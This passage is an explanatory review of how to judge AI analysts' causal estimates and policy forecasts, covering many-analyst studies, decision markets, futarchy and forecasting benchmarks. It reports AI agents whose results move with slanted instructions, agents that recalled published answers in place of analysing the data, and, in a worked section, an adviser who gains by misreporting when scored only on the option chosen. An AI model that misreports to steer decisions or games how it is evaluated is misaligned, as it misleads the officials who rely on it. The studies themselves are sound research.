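Rajeev Dehejia and Sadek Wahba reached a much more favorable conclusion in 1999. They kept only the survey members who resembled the trainees, and their estimates came close to the trial's. However, they used only the men with recorded earnings for 1974, and for this subset the trial's estimate was $1,794, about twice the original $886.

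Imbens and Xu reran the comparison with modern methods. When they restricted the data to people who were reasonably alike, the methods gave similar estimates. They then ran a placebo test, in which they estimated the training's effect on something it could not have affected, such as earnings in the year before it began. The correct estimate is zero, but the methods generally did not produce it. Several methods can therefore give similar estimates even when the comparison is unsound. Imbens and Xu conclude that non-experimental methods can sometimes match the results of a trial, and that researchers now have better tools for telling when they do.

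### What happens when many researchers analyse the same data

LaLonde varied the method himself, while later studies let other researchers choose it. Breznau, Rinke and colleagues (2022), in *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis*, gave 73 teams the same survey data from 31 countries and asked them to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policies. Of the 1,253 models the teams submitted with usable results, about a quarter showed a statistically significant negative effect, 17% showed a significant positive one, and the rest showed no clear effect. The teams reached 89 conclusions. They rejected the hypothesis in 54, supported it in 23, and said in 12 that the data could not test it.

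Breznau and colleagues expected to explain the differences between the teams' numbers. They recorded 107 choices that at least three teams had made, such as which countries to include and which statistical method to use. Those choices explained 2.6% of the variation, and the teams' expertise and beliefs explained at most another 1.2%, leaving about 95% unexplained.

Critics have good reasons to doubt that this result is devastating for social science. Engzell (2023), in *A universe of uncertainty hiding in plain sight*, points out that the teams were testing several hypotheses, since the data contained six measures of policy support and at least two of immigration. Much of the variation was also between models from the same team, and most results lay in a narrow range around zero, in line with an earlier published study. Breznau and Rinke (2023), in *Reply to Engzell*, answer that they wanted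 to recreate a common research situation, in which people have a hypothesis and data that look suitable. In *Reply to Mathur et al*, the team concedes that it should have paid more attention to the size of the effects. Auspurg and Bruderl (2021), in *Has the Credibility of the Social Sciences Been Credibly Destroyed?*, had made a similar objection to an earlier study of bias among soccer referees, arguing that its 29 teams disagreed mainly because the question was unclear.

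If so, a clearer question should help. Huntington-Klein and Portner (2025), in *The Sources of Researcher Variation in Economics*, tested this with 146 teams and a real policy, the DACA programme for immigrants who came to the United States as children. Each team made three estimates of how much the programme had changed the chance of working full-time. In the first round, the teams chose their own approach. In the second, the organisers specified whom to compare, and in the third they also supplied cleaned data.

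The middle half of the estimates spanned 3.1 percentage points in the first round, 4.0 in the second and 2.4 in the third. The spread grew in the second round largely because some teams didn't fully follow the instructions. Its fall in the third suggests that data cleaning matters a great deal, though the reduction in overall variance was not statistically significant. The median estimate also rose from 3.4 points in the second round to 5.1 in the third, although the question had not changed. A single team's paper would normally have shown readers one estimate and little of the data cleaning behind it.

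### AI analysts

Studies like these used to take years of volunteer work, but AI agents that write and run the analyses can do them in hours. Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, ran nearly 5,000 analyses with four models on three datasets. They told every agent exactly which quantity to estimate, which removed much of the ambiguity that critics had blamed for the disagreement in the human studies. The agents still disagreed, and their estimates on a question about television news and political views ranged from negative to positive.

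The agents' instructions strongly affected their conclusions. Bertran and colleagues told some agents that the hypothesis was implausible and pushed others to search hard for support. The share of analyses that supported the hypothesis differed between these groups by 34 to 66 percentage points, depending on the dataset. The largest gap was on data from a randomised trial, so randomising people doesn't protect a result from a slanted analysis. An AI auditor rejected a third of the runs, which narrowed the gap but did not close it.

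Calling the hypothesis plausible had only a modest effect in that study. Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, found that beliefs alone can matter more when agents have room to search. They gave agents the immigration data and a short statement of pro- or anti-immigration views, and told them all to analyse the data rigorously. Each agent tried 100 models in ten rounds and chose one to report. The two groups began with almost the same results, but by the end the gap between them was 72% as large as the gap between human researchers with opposing views on immigration. (Breznau's team had found no significant link between researchers' beliefs and their results, but a later analysis of 42 of the teams did.) A smaller gap between the two groups of agents appeared even after Miao and colleagues had scrambled the data so that immigration could have no real relationship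 with attitudes.

Reviewers mostly missed the problem. Of 160 reports on four questions, 137 passed an AI review. Human experts examined 40 of the reports, and a majority of them passed 31. Reviewers missed the problem because most of the reported analyses had no major error, and because they could not see the 99 other analyses that each agent had tried and left out.

### Why agreement between runs is weak evidence

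Asking a model the same question many times can help detect unstable answers. *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* (2026) found that results differ even between runs with identical settings, and recommends many runs with models from at least two providers. But stable answers may still be wrong, because a model can make the same error every time.

*When AI Analysts Disagree* (Gao and Xiao, 2026) shows how strong the habits are. Gao and Xiao had 150 Claude agents test six hypotheses about a stock-market fund. For market efficiency, 87% of the agents running one Claude model chose one type of measure, while every agent running another model chose a different type. All 150 fitted a trend line by the same basic method, and none used an approach that 58% of human teams had used on a similar task, though the wording of the instructions may partly explain this.

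The clearest warning comes from trading volume, which grew 6.1% a year according to agents that measured it in dollars and fell 4.6% according to agents that counted shares. The Claude agents were split between the two measures, but 34 of the 35 agents running OpenAI's Codex models counted shares, so their estimates were close together. Someone who had used only Codex might never have learned that the answer depended on the unit.

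A little arithmetic shows why more runs don't fix this. If the errors of any two runs have a correlation of ρ, then n runs are worth only this many independent ones:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

If the errors of different runs have a correlation of ρ = 0.5, the average of a hundred runs is about as accurate as the average of two independent runs. Averaging reduces the random part of the error but not the part that all the runs share.

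Letting the agents confer doesn't help much either. In Gao and Xiao's experiment, written reviews by other agents left the spread almost unchanged. Showing agents the five top-rated reports sharply reduced the spread among those using the same kind of measure, but mostly because agents copied. When measuring trading volume, 87% of the agents that had used dollars switched to shares, and 68% of those that had used shares switched to dollars.

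All these experiments used models that are now outdated. Better models should make fewer outright mistakes. But most of the disagreement came from choices that competent analysts could defend, so greater skill may not remove it.

### Checking an AI's causal claim

A reader can ask the model what would have happened without the policy, and where that estimate comes from. If the model's only evidence is that unemployment fell after a law passed, it has used the previous year as Y(0). If it cites a study, the reader can find the study's method in the table above and ask about the assumption in the last column. A placebo test is worth requesting whenever there are data from before the policy.

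It helps to ask the model for a list of **rival specifications**, each a complete set of choices about data and method, before it computes any results, and then to see the results of all of them. A blog post by tpmorris, in *Many analyses*, gives a sensible test of whether a rival is useful: it must estimate the same quantity, it must be able to give a different answer, and there must be real doubt about which version to believe. The dollar and share figures fail the first condition, so it makes more sense to clarify the question than to average them.

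Gao and Xiao automated this step for ten published papers. One agent listed the possible choices, another rejected invalid ones before any estimate existed, and others ran and checked the rest. The system reproduced every paper's main result. It then tried 1,755 variants, and the share that supported the published conclusion ranged across papers from none to more than three-quarters. The variants usually preserved the direction of an effect better than its statistical significance. The median cost was $56 a paper, far less than most policies cost. The main weakness is that choices left off the list go untested. *ForkSCOPE* (2026) reports that about a third of 1,120 items recovered from Bertran and colleagues' AI analyses fell outside a fixed list of expected decisions.

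It also helps to give the question to separate sessions with opposite slants and see how far the answer moves. Miao and colleagues propose measuring this with the m-value, the probability that a plausible analysis would give a result at least as extreme as the reported one. A low m-value is a reason to ask how the analyst chose the result, though it doesn't prove the result is wrong.

**Evaluators can test the model on a case with a known answer.** As in LaLonde's exercise, they can take a trial of a similar policy, hide the control group, give the model the participants and some outside comparison data, and see how close its estimate comes to the trial's result. Researchers still use LaLonde's data in this way. *Sensitivity Analysis for Treatment Effects in Difference-in-Differences Models using Riesz Representation* (2025) describes earlier work that reported each estimate as a ratio to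 the trial's result, with 1 a perfect match.

LaLonde's own data are a poor choice for testing an AI, though, because the answer was published decades ago. In Bertran and colleagues' pilot runs, some agents recalled published findings about the soccer referees instead of analysing the data. An unpublished trial is much better. Even then, good results on job training show only that a model can handle job training, and there is no trial of a national stimulus to test it on.

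## Judging predictions about a proposed policy

A finance minister choosing between a payroll tax and a sales tax may ask a language model how each would affect unemployment. The model gives two conditional forecasts, which predict what would happen if someone took a stated action. If the minister picks the payroll tax, people can eventually check that forecast against unemployment figures, but no one can ever check the sales tax forecast, even though the choice depended on both.

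### "If we choose it" and "because we chose it"

A conditional forecast can mislead even if it comes true. Suppose next year's economy is equally likely to be strong or weak, and a proposed payroll tax would raise unemployment by half a percentage point in either case. Suppose also that the government will adopt the tax only if the economy is strong.

| Economy | Unemployment without the tax | Unemployment with the tax | What the government does |
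|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 4.0% | 4.5% | Introduces the tax |
| Weak | 8.0% | 8.5% | Drops the tax |

A well-informed forecaster would predict 4.5% unemployment if the government introduces the tax and 8.0% if it doesn't. Both forecasts are correct, and whichever one is tested will score very well. But a minister who takes the difference between them as the tax's effect will conclude that the tax cuts unemployment by 3.5 points, when it raises unemployment by 0.5 points.

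The forecaster estimates P(X | A), the probability of X given that A happens. The minister needs P(X | do(A)), the probability of X if someone makes A happen. The two can differ when the decision to do A is evidence about something else that affects X. *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, a post by the blogger Dynomight, gives the example of forecasting the chance of nuclear war if President Trump orders a no-fly zone over Ukraine. Forecasters would consider the danger of American and Russian forces clashing. They would also reason that a president who gave such an order might be willing to take other risks, which would not be effects of the no-fly zone.

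Language models can easily mix up the two quantities, because they learn from records of governments that had reasons for choosing their policies. A simple precaution is to ask the model for two forecasts, one assuming the government chooses the policy and one assuming a lottery imposes it. For the payroll tax, the right answers are 4.5% and 6.5%. If a model gives the same figure for both, it should be able to explain why the government's choice gives no information about other conditions that affect the outcome.

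### Why an adviser may misreport

Grading the adviser can make matters worse. Suppose a ministry funds whichever of two programmes its adviser rates more likely to succeed, then grades the adviser by the Brier score on that programme alone. The adviser believes programme A has a 60% chance of success and programme B has a 10% chance.

If the adviser is honest, the ministry funds A, and the adviser's expected score is 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24. If the adviser claims that A has no chance, the ministry funds B, and the expected score is 0.1 × 0.9² + 0.9 × 0.1² = 0.09. Lower scores are better, so the adviser gets a better score by steering the ministry towards a programme that will probably fail. The forecast for B is honest, and nobody will test the lie about A. The Brier score rewards honesty about any single event, but here the adviser can influence which event the ministry scores.

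The same thing can happen in a decision market, where traders forecast the result of each option and the organiser cancels all bets on the options not chosen. Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014), in *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making*, describe a company choosing between solar and wind power. The market gives solar a 2/3 chance of profit and wind 2/5. The last trader agrees about wind but thinks solar's chance is only 1/3. Traders earn points for improving on the previous forecast. If the trader reports honestly, the company picks wind and the trader earns nothing, having left the wind forecast unchanged. The trader can expect to gain 2/9 of a point by correcting the solar forecast but falsely claiming that wind has no chance of profit, so that the company picks solar.

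No cleverer formula removes the problem. Othman and Sandholm showed in 2010 that if a decision-maker always takes the option that looks best, no scoring rule can make honesty the adviser's uniquely best strategy. Chen, Kash and colleagues worked out what a decision market needs instead. Every option must have some chance of being chosen, whatever the forecasts say, and the organiser must divide the score by that chance:

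adjusted score = ordinary score / chance of choosing that option

They compare this to a teaching assistant who has time to mark only one question on each exam. Students will neglect any question they know the assistant won't mark, and will put less work into questions the assistant is unlikely to mark unless those carry more weight.

In the ministry's case, suppose the favourite gets the money 95% of the time and the other programme 5% of the time. An honest adviser's expected score is now 0.95 × (0.24 / 0.95) + 0.05 × (0.09 / 0.05) = 0.33. The funding probabilities cancel out, so the adviser gains nothing by changing which programme is the favourite. Claiming that A has no chance raises the expected score on A from 0.24 to 0.60, and the total from 0.33 to 0.69.

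The drawback is that one time in twenty the ministry must fund a programme it expects to fail. On average, this lowers the chance of success by 2.5 percentage points (5% of the 50-point gap). The ministry could reduce the one-in-twenty chance to 1%, but it would then have to multiply the score by 100 whenever the unlikely draw came up, and the adviser's pay could depend on a single unlikely result. A ministry might accept such a lottery for two small training schemes, but it is hard to imagine a cabinet reforming pensions against its own judgment because of a random number.

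Some methods avoid the lottery, but they have drawbacks. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) proposes asking experts to forecast a proxy, so that the decision-maker can take the option with the best forecast. This helps only to the extent that the proxy tracks what the decision-maker cares about. A ministry can also ask a single adviser for a recommendation and pay a bonus if the chosen programme succeeds. The adviser then does best by naming programme A, but the ministry doesn't learn whether A's chance of success is 60% or 15%.

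### Futarchy

The economist Robin Hanson recalls in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw* that he described decision markets in 1999 and soon called their use in government futarchy. Under futarchy, elected politicians would define a measure of national welfare, and the government would adopt a policy if traders expected welfare to be higher with it than without it. The idea is attractive because traders with money at stake have a reason to look for information that officials lack or ignore.

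Dynomight objects that the prices won't measure effects even if the market makes the decision. In an example with two coins, coin A lands heads 60% of the time, while coin B is a trick coin that has a 59% chance of always landing heads and a 41% chance of always landing tails. Traders buy contracts on each coin that pay $1 if it lands heads. The organiser flips the coin whose contract has the higher price, and holders of the other contract get their money back.

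Coin A is the better bet, but traders will pay more for B if they expect the truth about it to come out before the flip. If B always lands heads, its price will rise, the organiser will flip it and the contract will pay $1. If it always lands tails, its price will collapse and the buyer will get a refund. A buyer who pays U therefore breaks even when U = 0.59 × 1 + 0.41 × U, which gives U = $1. The result would be the same if the chance that B always lands heads were only 10%, so the early price is almost no guide to B's quality. When Bolton Bailey ran a real market on these coins, traders at first bid B far above A, but prices were sound by the close, after the truth about B had come out.

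Hanson agrees that basing decisions on such prices would be a mistake. He says the bias arises when new information comes out after traders set a price but before someone decides. He proposes letting people with inside information trade, announcing the time of the decision just beforehand, or deciding at random. If nobody knows when the decision will come, the organiser can run a new market before each possible date and include "wait" among the options.

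These remedies should work for a decision with a fixed date and few secrets. They are harder to apply to a cabinet, because ministers learn things in private until the vote, and few countries would let them bet on their own decisions. Cryptocurrency projects face a related problem when they use markets to choose the proposal that will most increase the value of their token. *Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper* describes ways for a proposer to push up the price without creating matching value, and concludes that human reviewers are still necessary. Dynomight wants more conditional markets but would treat their prices like observational statistics. That seems a sensible way to treat a language model's conditional forecasts too.

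### How well language models predict experiments

Experiments avoid both difficulties, because researchers draw lots and then observe both groups. This makes it possible to score a model's predictions of effects.

*Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (2024), by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, describes an early test in which GPT-4 simulated how Americans would respond in 70 survey experiments. The predicted effects had a correlation of 0.85 with the real ones, at least as high as human forecasters achieved. The version published in 2026, *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments*, reports that the model systematically overestimated the size of the effects. A high correlation doesn't rule this out, because a model that doubled every effect would have a perfect correlation of 1, even though its predictions would make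 a cost-benefit analysis badly wrong.

Field experiments come closer to policy because they measure what people do. *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (Chen, Hu and Lu, 2025) tested models on 1,261 conclusions from 276 field experiments in economics journals. For each one, a model had to choose between the true conclusion, its reverse and a version with no relationship. GPT-4o was right 78% of the time. Over 20 attempts at each question, it was nearly always right on 71% of the conclusions and nearly always wrong on 18%. It did even better on papers published in 2024, after its training data ended, but that data may still have included their results, because economists often circulate drafts for years before a journal publishes them.

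The best evidence so far comes from Vivalt's *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (2026), which covers 1,459 effects from 36 papers. Vivalt searched for earlier disclosures of results, including seminar abstracts and press coverage, and dropped any paper that had one. The AI models saw only the researchers' registered plans and had no internet access.

GPT-6 Astra, the newest model in the study, forecast 862 effects from the 21 papers released since May 2026. Its median error was 0.053 standard deviations, or 0.8 points on an exam where scores have a standard deviation of 15 points. But the effects were small, so a fairer test is to compare the model with a simple rule.

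| Forecast | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.021 |
| Average effect in the other papers | 0.035 |
| Always predict no effect | 0.040 |

The model's squared error was 47% lower than the error from always predicting no effect. Taking square roots gives a typical effect of about 0.20 standard deviations and a typical error of about 0.15. Some of that error is chance variation in the trials, but a ministry should still treat a forecast of 0.2 as compatible with an effect of 0.1 or 0.3.

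The models' uncertainty estimates were also fairly accurate. For five of the six models, the ranges meant to contain 80% of results contained 75% to 83% of them, and wider ranges went with larger errors. Humans do worse at this. DellaVigna and Vivalt (2025) found in *Forecasting Social Science* that people who were more confident in their forecasts tended to be less accurate, and that expertise in a field didn't help.

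Vivalt's sample includes trials in Kenya, India, Sierra Leone and Brazil, but an average over all the papers can't show whether the models do as well in those countries as elsewhere. Results from older and smaller models give some reason to doubt that they do. Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, had three such models simulate 59,508 participants in a climate experiment covering 62 countries. The models' estimates of the treatment effects were off by about 9 points on a 100-point scale, roughly twice the error of simple regressions, and were worst for behaviour. One model also exaggerated the weak link between belief in climate change and action, with a correlation of 0.39 in its simulated data and 0.11 in the human data.

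Current models may well do better, but Li and Ji also found a fault in how people check such simulations. Showing the models answers from similar real respondents made the simulated answers more lifelike but made the estimated effects worse in eight of nine comparisons. Reproducing a country's opinion polls is therefore not enough to establish that a model can predict what a policy would do there. *SocioBench* (2025) found that even at simulating survey answers, models were generally less accurate for African respondents than for those from Europe, North America and Oceania.

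### From an experiment to a national policy

Of the 36 papers in Vivalt's sample, 34 report randomised experiments. The other two study school phone bans and limits on buying sugary drinks with American food benefits, which look much more like the questions a ministry asks. A model could correctly predict the result of every experiment and still be wrong about a national policy, for at least three reasons.

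One difference between a trial and a national programme is scale. A tutoring trial may need 50 tutors, and its organisers can hire the best 50 who apply. A national programme may need 20,000, who will on average be less able and have less supervision, so its pupils get different tutoring from the pupils in the trial.

Policies also change prices, wages and competition once everyone is subject to them, which economists call general-equilibrium effects. Suppose a town has 10,000 jobseekers and 5,000 vacancies. A trial trains 100 of the jobseekers, and 60 of them find work instead of the usual 50. If the number of vacancies is fixed, the ten extra jobs would otherwise have gone to people outside the trial. Training all 10,000 would therefore have no effect on total employment, even though the trial's result and a model's forecast of it are both correct. In reality, firms might create some jobs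 in response to better-trained workers, so the true effect could lie anywhere between zero and the trial's estimate, and the trial can't show where.

Experiments can also be too short to show a policy's effects. A survey experiment measures what people say soon after reading a message, and a field trial may follow participants for a year. But a pension reform works through decisions that people make over 40 years, and a subsidy that looks cheap at first can become expensive once firms learn to exploit it.

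### What a ministry can do

A pilot can show whether a programme is workable. But if officials choose the pilot areas, they will tend to pick places with keen staff, and the results will partly reflect that choice. It is better to choose the areas by lot, which is easiest during the rollout, when a ministry often can't start everywhere at once.

Suppose a ministry plans free breakfasts in the schools of 200 districts to raise attendance. It could start in 50 districts each September for four years, in random order. In the first year, the 150 districts still waiting show what attendance would have been without breakfasts. Because the order doesn't depend on the economy or the ministers' intentions, the difference between forecasts of attendance with and without breakfasts reflects only the effect of the breakfasts. Both forecasts can be checked, because some districts get breakfasts while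 others wait. The ministry also gives up much less than it would with the lottery in a decision market, because it delays a policy in some districts but never has to adopt one that it expects to fail everywhere.

Before the first September, the ministry should record the model's prediction, for example that attendance will be 2 points higher in the first 50 districts than in the other 150, with an 80% range from 0 to 4. It should also record the exact question, the full prompt, the model's version and the date. To show whether the model added anything, it should include the officials' own forecast and a simple baseline such as "no effect". Vivalt found that models tended to do better with longer study plans, so the ministry should describe the programme in detail. It should then keep the forecast sealed, because schools that hear about it might change what they do.

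Chance differences between districts limit the precision of this check. If average attendance varies between districts with a standard deviation of 5 points, the comparison has a margin of error of about 1.6 points from chance alone. A measured rise of 1 point would not refute a forecast of a 2-point rise, though a fall of 1 point would count heavily against it. Attendance records from earlier years and predictions from a language model can both narrow the margin. *Leveraging Large Language Models to Improve Precision in Randomized Controlled Trials* (2026) describes a way to include the predictions without biasing the result.

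One rollout gives little evidence about a model's skill, so the ministry should keep the same records for every programme it staggers. Researchers already do something similar with human forecasters. The Social Science Prediction Platform, a website that collects predictions of research results, has asked people to forecast the effect of exempting food from value-added tax in Papua New Guinea.

The later waves of a staggered rollout can show whether the effect survives as the programme grows. Staggering can also capture some general-equilibrium effects if the ministry draws lots between whole local labour markets, so that most of the people who lose jobs to trainees live in the areas it is measuring. Staggering does little to test long-term forecasts, because no comparison group remains once the last district has joined. Some policies, such as a central bank's interest rate, apply to the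 whole country at once and can't be staggered.

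## Judging long-range forecasts and forecasts of single events

A staggered rollout can show within a year or two whether school breakfasts raise attendance. Finding out whether they also raise today's ten-year-olds' earnings at 40 takes thirty years. A forecast of that effect by today's language model can therefore be scored only in the 2050s, too late to guide anyone's use of the model or to serve as a reward in its training. At best, the score will show how well the methods of the 2020s worked.

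A forecast of a single event may resolve sooner than a long-range one, but one outcome is too little to judge a forecaster by. In both cases, people rely instead on the forecaster's record on other questions. Whether that is reasonable depends on how much those questions resemble the one at hand.

### What past long-range forecasts show

Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, looked for the track record of forecasts made at least ten years ahead and found little to learn from. Many of the forecasts were too vague to judge. One from 1964 predicted a central data store "with wide access" between 1971 and 1991, which could be right or wrong depending on whether wide access means thousands of users or billions. Precise forecasts could also be hard to judge. A 1980 forecast said that 400 cities would have more than a million people by 2000, but the checkers' sources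 had no figures for exactly that year. Forecasters also rarely gave probabilities, and without a simple baseline for comparison, nobody could tell a difficult forecast from an easy one.

Anyone who asks a language model about 2050 can avoid most of these faults by getting it to state an exact quantity, a source that will publish that quantity, a probability and a baseline. They will still have to wait for the outcome, but they will then be able to score the forecast against it.

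The psychologist Philip Tetlock ran one of the few studies that did this. In 1988 and 1997 he asked small groups of forecasters how likely each of 21 candidates was to declare itself a nuclear power, with a test explosion to prove it, within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 he also asked 40 questions about secessions and border changes. The last forecasts came due in 2022, and Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, scored them. (Lower Brier scores are better.)

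| Average Brier score | 5 years | 10 years | 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons: specialists | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Nuclear weapons: other forecasters | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| Nuclear weapons: base rate for every country | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Borders: specialists | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Borders: other forecasters | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Borders: base rate for every case | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.17 |

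The base-rate rows show the score from assigning every case the frequency with which changes actually occurred. Nobody could have known those frequencies in advance, so the base rate is harder to beat than it looks. At 25 years, the nuclear specialists beat it easily. On average, they gave a probability of 72% to the cases in which a country went nuclear and 9% to the others. On borders, specialists did no better than other forecasters. Errors on border questions grew about two and a half times as fast with the length of the forecast as errors on nuclear questions, and at 25 years the forecasters were only slightly ahead of the base rate.

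This refutes the claim that nobody can forecast anything 25 years ahead, but it supports little else. Tetlock and colleagues deliberately chose slow-moving subjects to give forecasters a "sporting chance". There were only 4 nuclear specialists in 1988 and 11 in 1997, and they spent about a minute on each country. Only India, Pakistan and North Korea changed status, so the specialists' hits all come from those three countries. But the specialists kept their lead when Tetlock and colleagues rescored the forecasts as if Iran had gone nuclear too, so the result is not entirely luck.

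Averaging several people's forecasts helped most for forecasts 25 years ahead, probably because their errors were largely random and cancelled out. Averaging many runs of one language model should help less, since the runs share many of their errors.

Borders and nuclear arsenals rarely change, but AI changes quickly, and forecasters have underestimated its progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of AI forecasts and found that superforecasters (people with a proven record in forecasting tournaments) and the general public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it too, but by less. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the two companies passed $100 billion in July. Todd had predicted that AI would score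 32% on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test, by the end of the year, but it had reached 94% by September.

One of these cases shows that evidence against a long-range forecast can appear early. In December 2024, the median forecast of more than a thousand AI researchers was that AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, by about 2054. Levent Alpöge used Claude to prove one of these, the Riemann Hypothesis, in November 2026. A median of 2054 leaves room for earlier dates, but even Todd, who was more bullish than most, had put the chance of AI solving such a problem by the end of 2027 at only 7%.

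*AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, erred in the other direction and predicted faster progress than occurred. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who co-wrote it, estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and later raised this to about 75%. Most forecasters were also right that AI would have had little effect on GDP and employment by now. Todd attributes many of his own misses to one uncertainty, whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would last. If other forecasters made the same mistake, their many wrong answers are closer to one large error than to many independent ones. It would therefore be rash to conclude that forecasts of technology are generally too cautious.

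### Backtesting

Backtesting avoids the wait for an outcome. Evaluators ask a model a question whose outcome is already known, tell it to use only what people knew before that outcome, and score the answer at once. But later knowledge is hard to keep out. Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, distinguish leaks through the evidence a model retrieves from leaks through its training data.

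Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, found both, along with a third that comes from the questions themselves. Suppose an evaluator in 2025 uses a question from 2021, "Will Queen Elizabeth live to be 100?" She would have turned 100 in 2026, so a model that knows it is 2025 and that the answer is already known can deduce that the answer is no. At least 3.8% of the questions in one published test set revealed their answers in this way, as did at least 10% in another. The remedy is to use only questions whose answers would be known by the time of the test, whatever the outcome.

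Search engines leak later information in less obvious ways. Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" and restricted the results to pages from before December 2018. The Wuhan Institute of Virology featured prominently, though most people had no reason to look for it until the pandemic. Even if the pages were old, today's search engine had ranked them. Training also leaks later information, because a model's official cutoff date is only a rough guide to what its training data covers. One version of GPT-4o, with a stated cutoff of October 2023, said it knew of no meeting between Biden and Xi that year. When told that its cutoff was November, it gave the correct date of their mid-November meeting, although it may have guessed from earlier news. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of such evidence, casts doubt on claims that AI has matched superforecasters when those claims rest on backtests.

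*HINDCAST* (Ye, Dineen and colleagues, 2026) prevented models from finding later information through search. It tested them on 216 resolved questions from the prediction market Polymarket and let them search only a frozen archive of 18.3 million Reddit posts and comments, each with the exact time of posting. A filter removed everything written after the date of the forecast, and all the models were older than the events. Searching the archive still improved the scores of eight of the nine models, in the best case from 0.234 to 0.179, but it made forecasts worse where Reddit had offered only speculation.

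This is a real fix, but it doesn't help with long-range forecasts, because the models made their forecasts one day before each market closed. Ye and colleagues also used the known outcomes to pick questions on which the archive held strong evidence, and a forecaster facing an open question can't be sure of having such evidence. Backtesting a 25-year forecast in the same way would require a model with no knowledge of anything after about 2001. Researchers do train models only on older text, but a good score for one of those models would not be evidence about the model the ministry is using.

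### Early results as substitutes

The ministry could measure something that changes early, which economists call a surrogate, and use it to predict the late outcome. Suppose the breakfasts raise attendance by 2 percentage points, and older records show that each extra point of attendance goes with $150 more in yearly earnings at 40. The ministry could then estimate that the breakfasts raise yearly earnings at 40 by $300.

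The estimate is valid only if attendance carries the whole effect. In symbols, where E means the average:

E(earnings | attendance, breakfasts) = E(earnings | attendance, no breakfasts)

The estimate assumes that, once we know a pupil's attendance, also knowing whether the school served breakfast would not help us predict the pupil's earnings. This assumption could easily be wrong. If breakfasts also help pupils concentrate, and this raises their earnings by another $200 a year, the estimate is too low. If the extra pupils come to eat and learn nothing, the predicted $300 will never appear, even though the attendance figures are correct.

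The economist Susan Athey and colleagues developed a method that combines several early measures into one index. Adding test scores and health to attendance leaves fewer ways for breakfasts to affect earnings without the index showing it. But nobody can confirm that the index captures them all until the earnings data exist. Another weakness is that the $150 figure comes from people who are 40 now and left school more than twenty years ago, and the job market may reward attendance differently by the 2050s.

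When a language model supports a forecast of a policy's effect in 2050 with a result expected in 2028, it helps to ask the model how the policy could change the 2050 outcome without changing the 2028 one. If the model can name several plausible ways, a good result in 2028 is weak support for the forecast.

### How accurate AI forecasters are on short questions

The remaining shortcut is to trust whoever forecasts the near future well. By late 2026 that would include the best AI systems. Superforecasters used to be clearly ahead of AI models on ForecastBench, a continuing test run by the Forecasting Research Institute. The institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* gave a Brier score (lower is better) of 0.081 for superforecasters and 0.101 for the best model, GPT-4.5, and projected that models would catch up in late 2026. In July 2026, slightly earlier than projected,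 the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported no detectable difference between superforecasters and the leading systems.

In *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, Harford (2026) gives later scores on an index where 100 is perfect and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 50. Superforecasters scored 68.9, the best specialised AI system 68.8, ordinary people 62.8 and language models without special tuning a little over 61. As Harford describes the index, a forecaster would score 68.9 by assigning a probability of 68.9% to every event that happened and 31.1% to every event that didn't, which is well short of certainty.

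ForecastBench compares current AI systems with superforecasters who answered different questions in 2024, which weakens the comparison. The institute adjusts for the questions' difficulty but accepts that the adjustment becomes less reliable over time. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the AI systems are being compared with a fixed record of past performance. Good Judgment has a commercial interest because it sells superforecasters' services, but the objection is correct. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

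The forecasting site Metaculus avoids the problem by giving people and AI systems the same questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a gap too small to distinguish from luck (p = 0.935). Four of the ten professionals still outscored every individual bot. In the second quarter of 2025, the gap between the teams had been 20 points. Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who had argued a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best humans on political questions, has changed his mind, though he now works with a company that makes an AI agent for forecasting. His *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) notes that AI agents held five of the top ten places in a Metaculus tournament in August 2026.

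Some of this skill may come from prediction markets. On part of ForecastBench, forecasters can see the current market price. *The Copier Line* (Dominus 2026), a pseudonymous analysis, tested whether any forecaster did better than repeating that price. Of 527 forecasters, 442 did worse, and none did reliably better after a correction for the number of tests. The superforecasters' median didn't either, so the result doesn't show a weakness specific to AI. But most policy questions have no market, and a model that forecasts well when it can see a price may do worse without one.

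The evidence therefore supports treating the best AI systems as roughly equal to the best human forecasters on questions that resolve within months. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, accepts this and points out that nobody yet knows how quickly the skill declines on other kinds of question. There is some reason to think it would carry over to longer-range questions within a subject, since the nuclear specialists in Tetlock's study were ahead at 5 years and still ahead at 25. But superforecasters, who earned their reputation on questions about the next few months, badly underestimated AI. Results on short-range questions also don't always show which group forecasts better. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy* found that superforecasters and domain experts in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament were about equally accurate on such questions.

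### What one event can show

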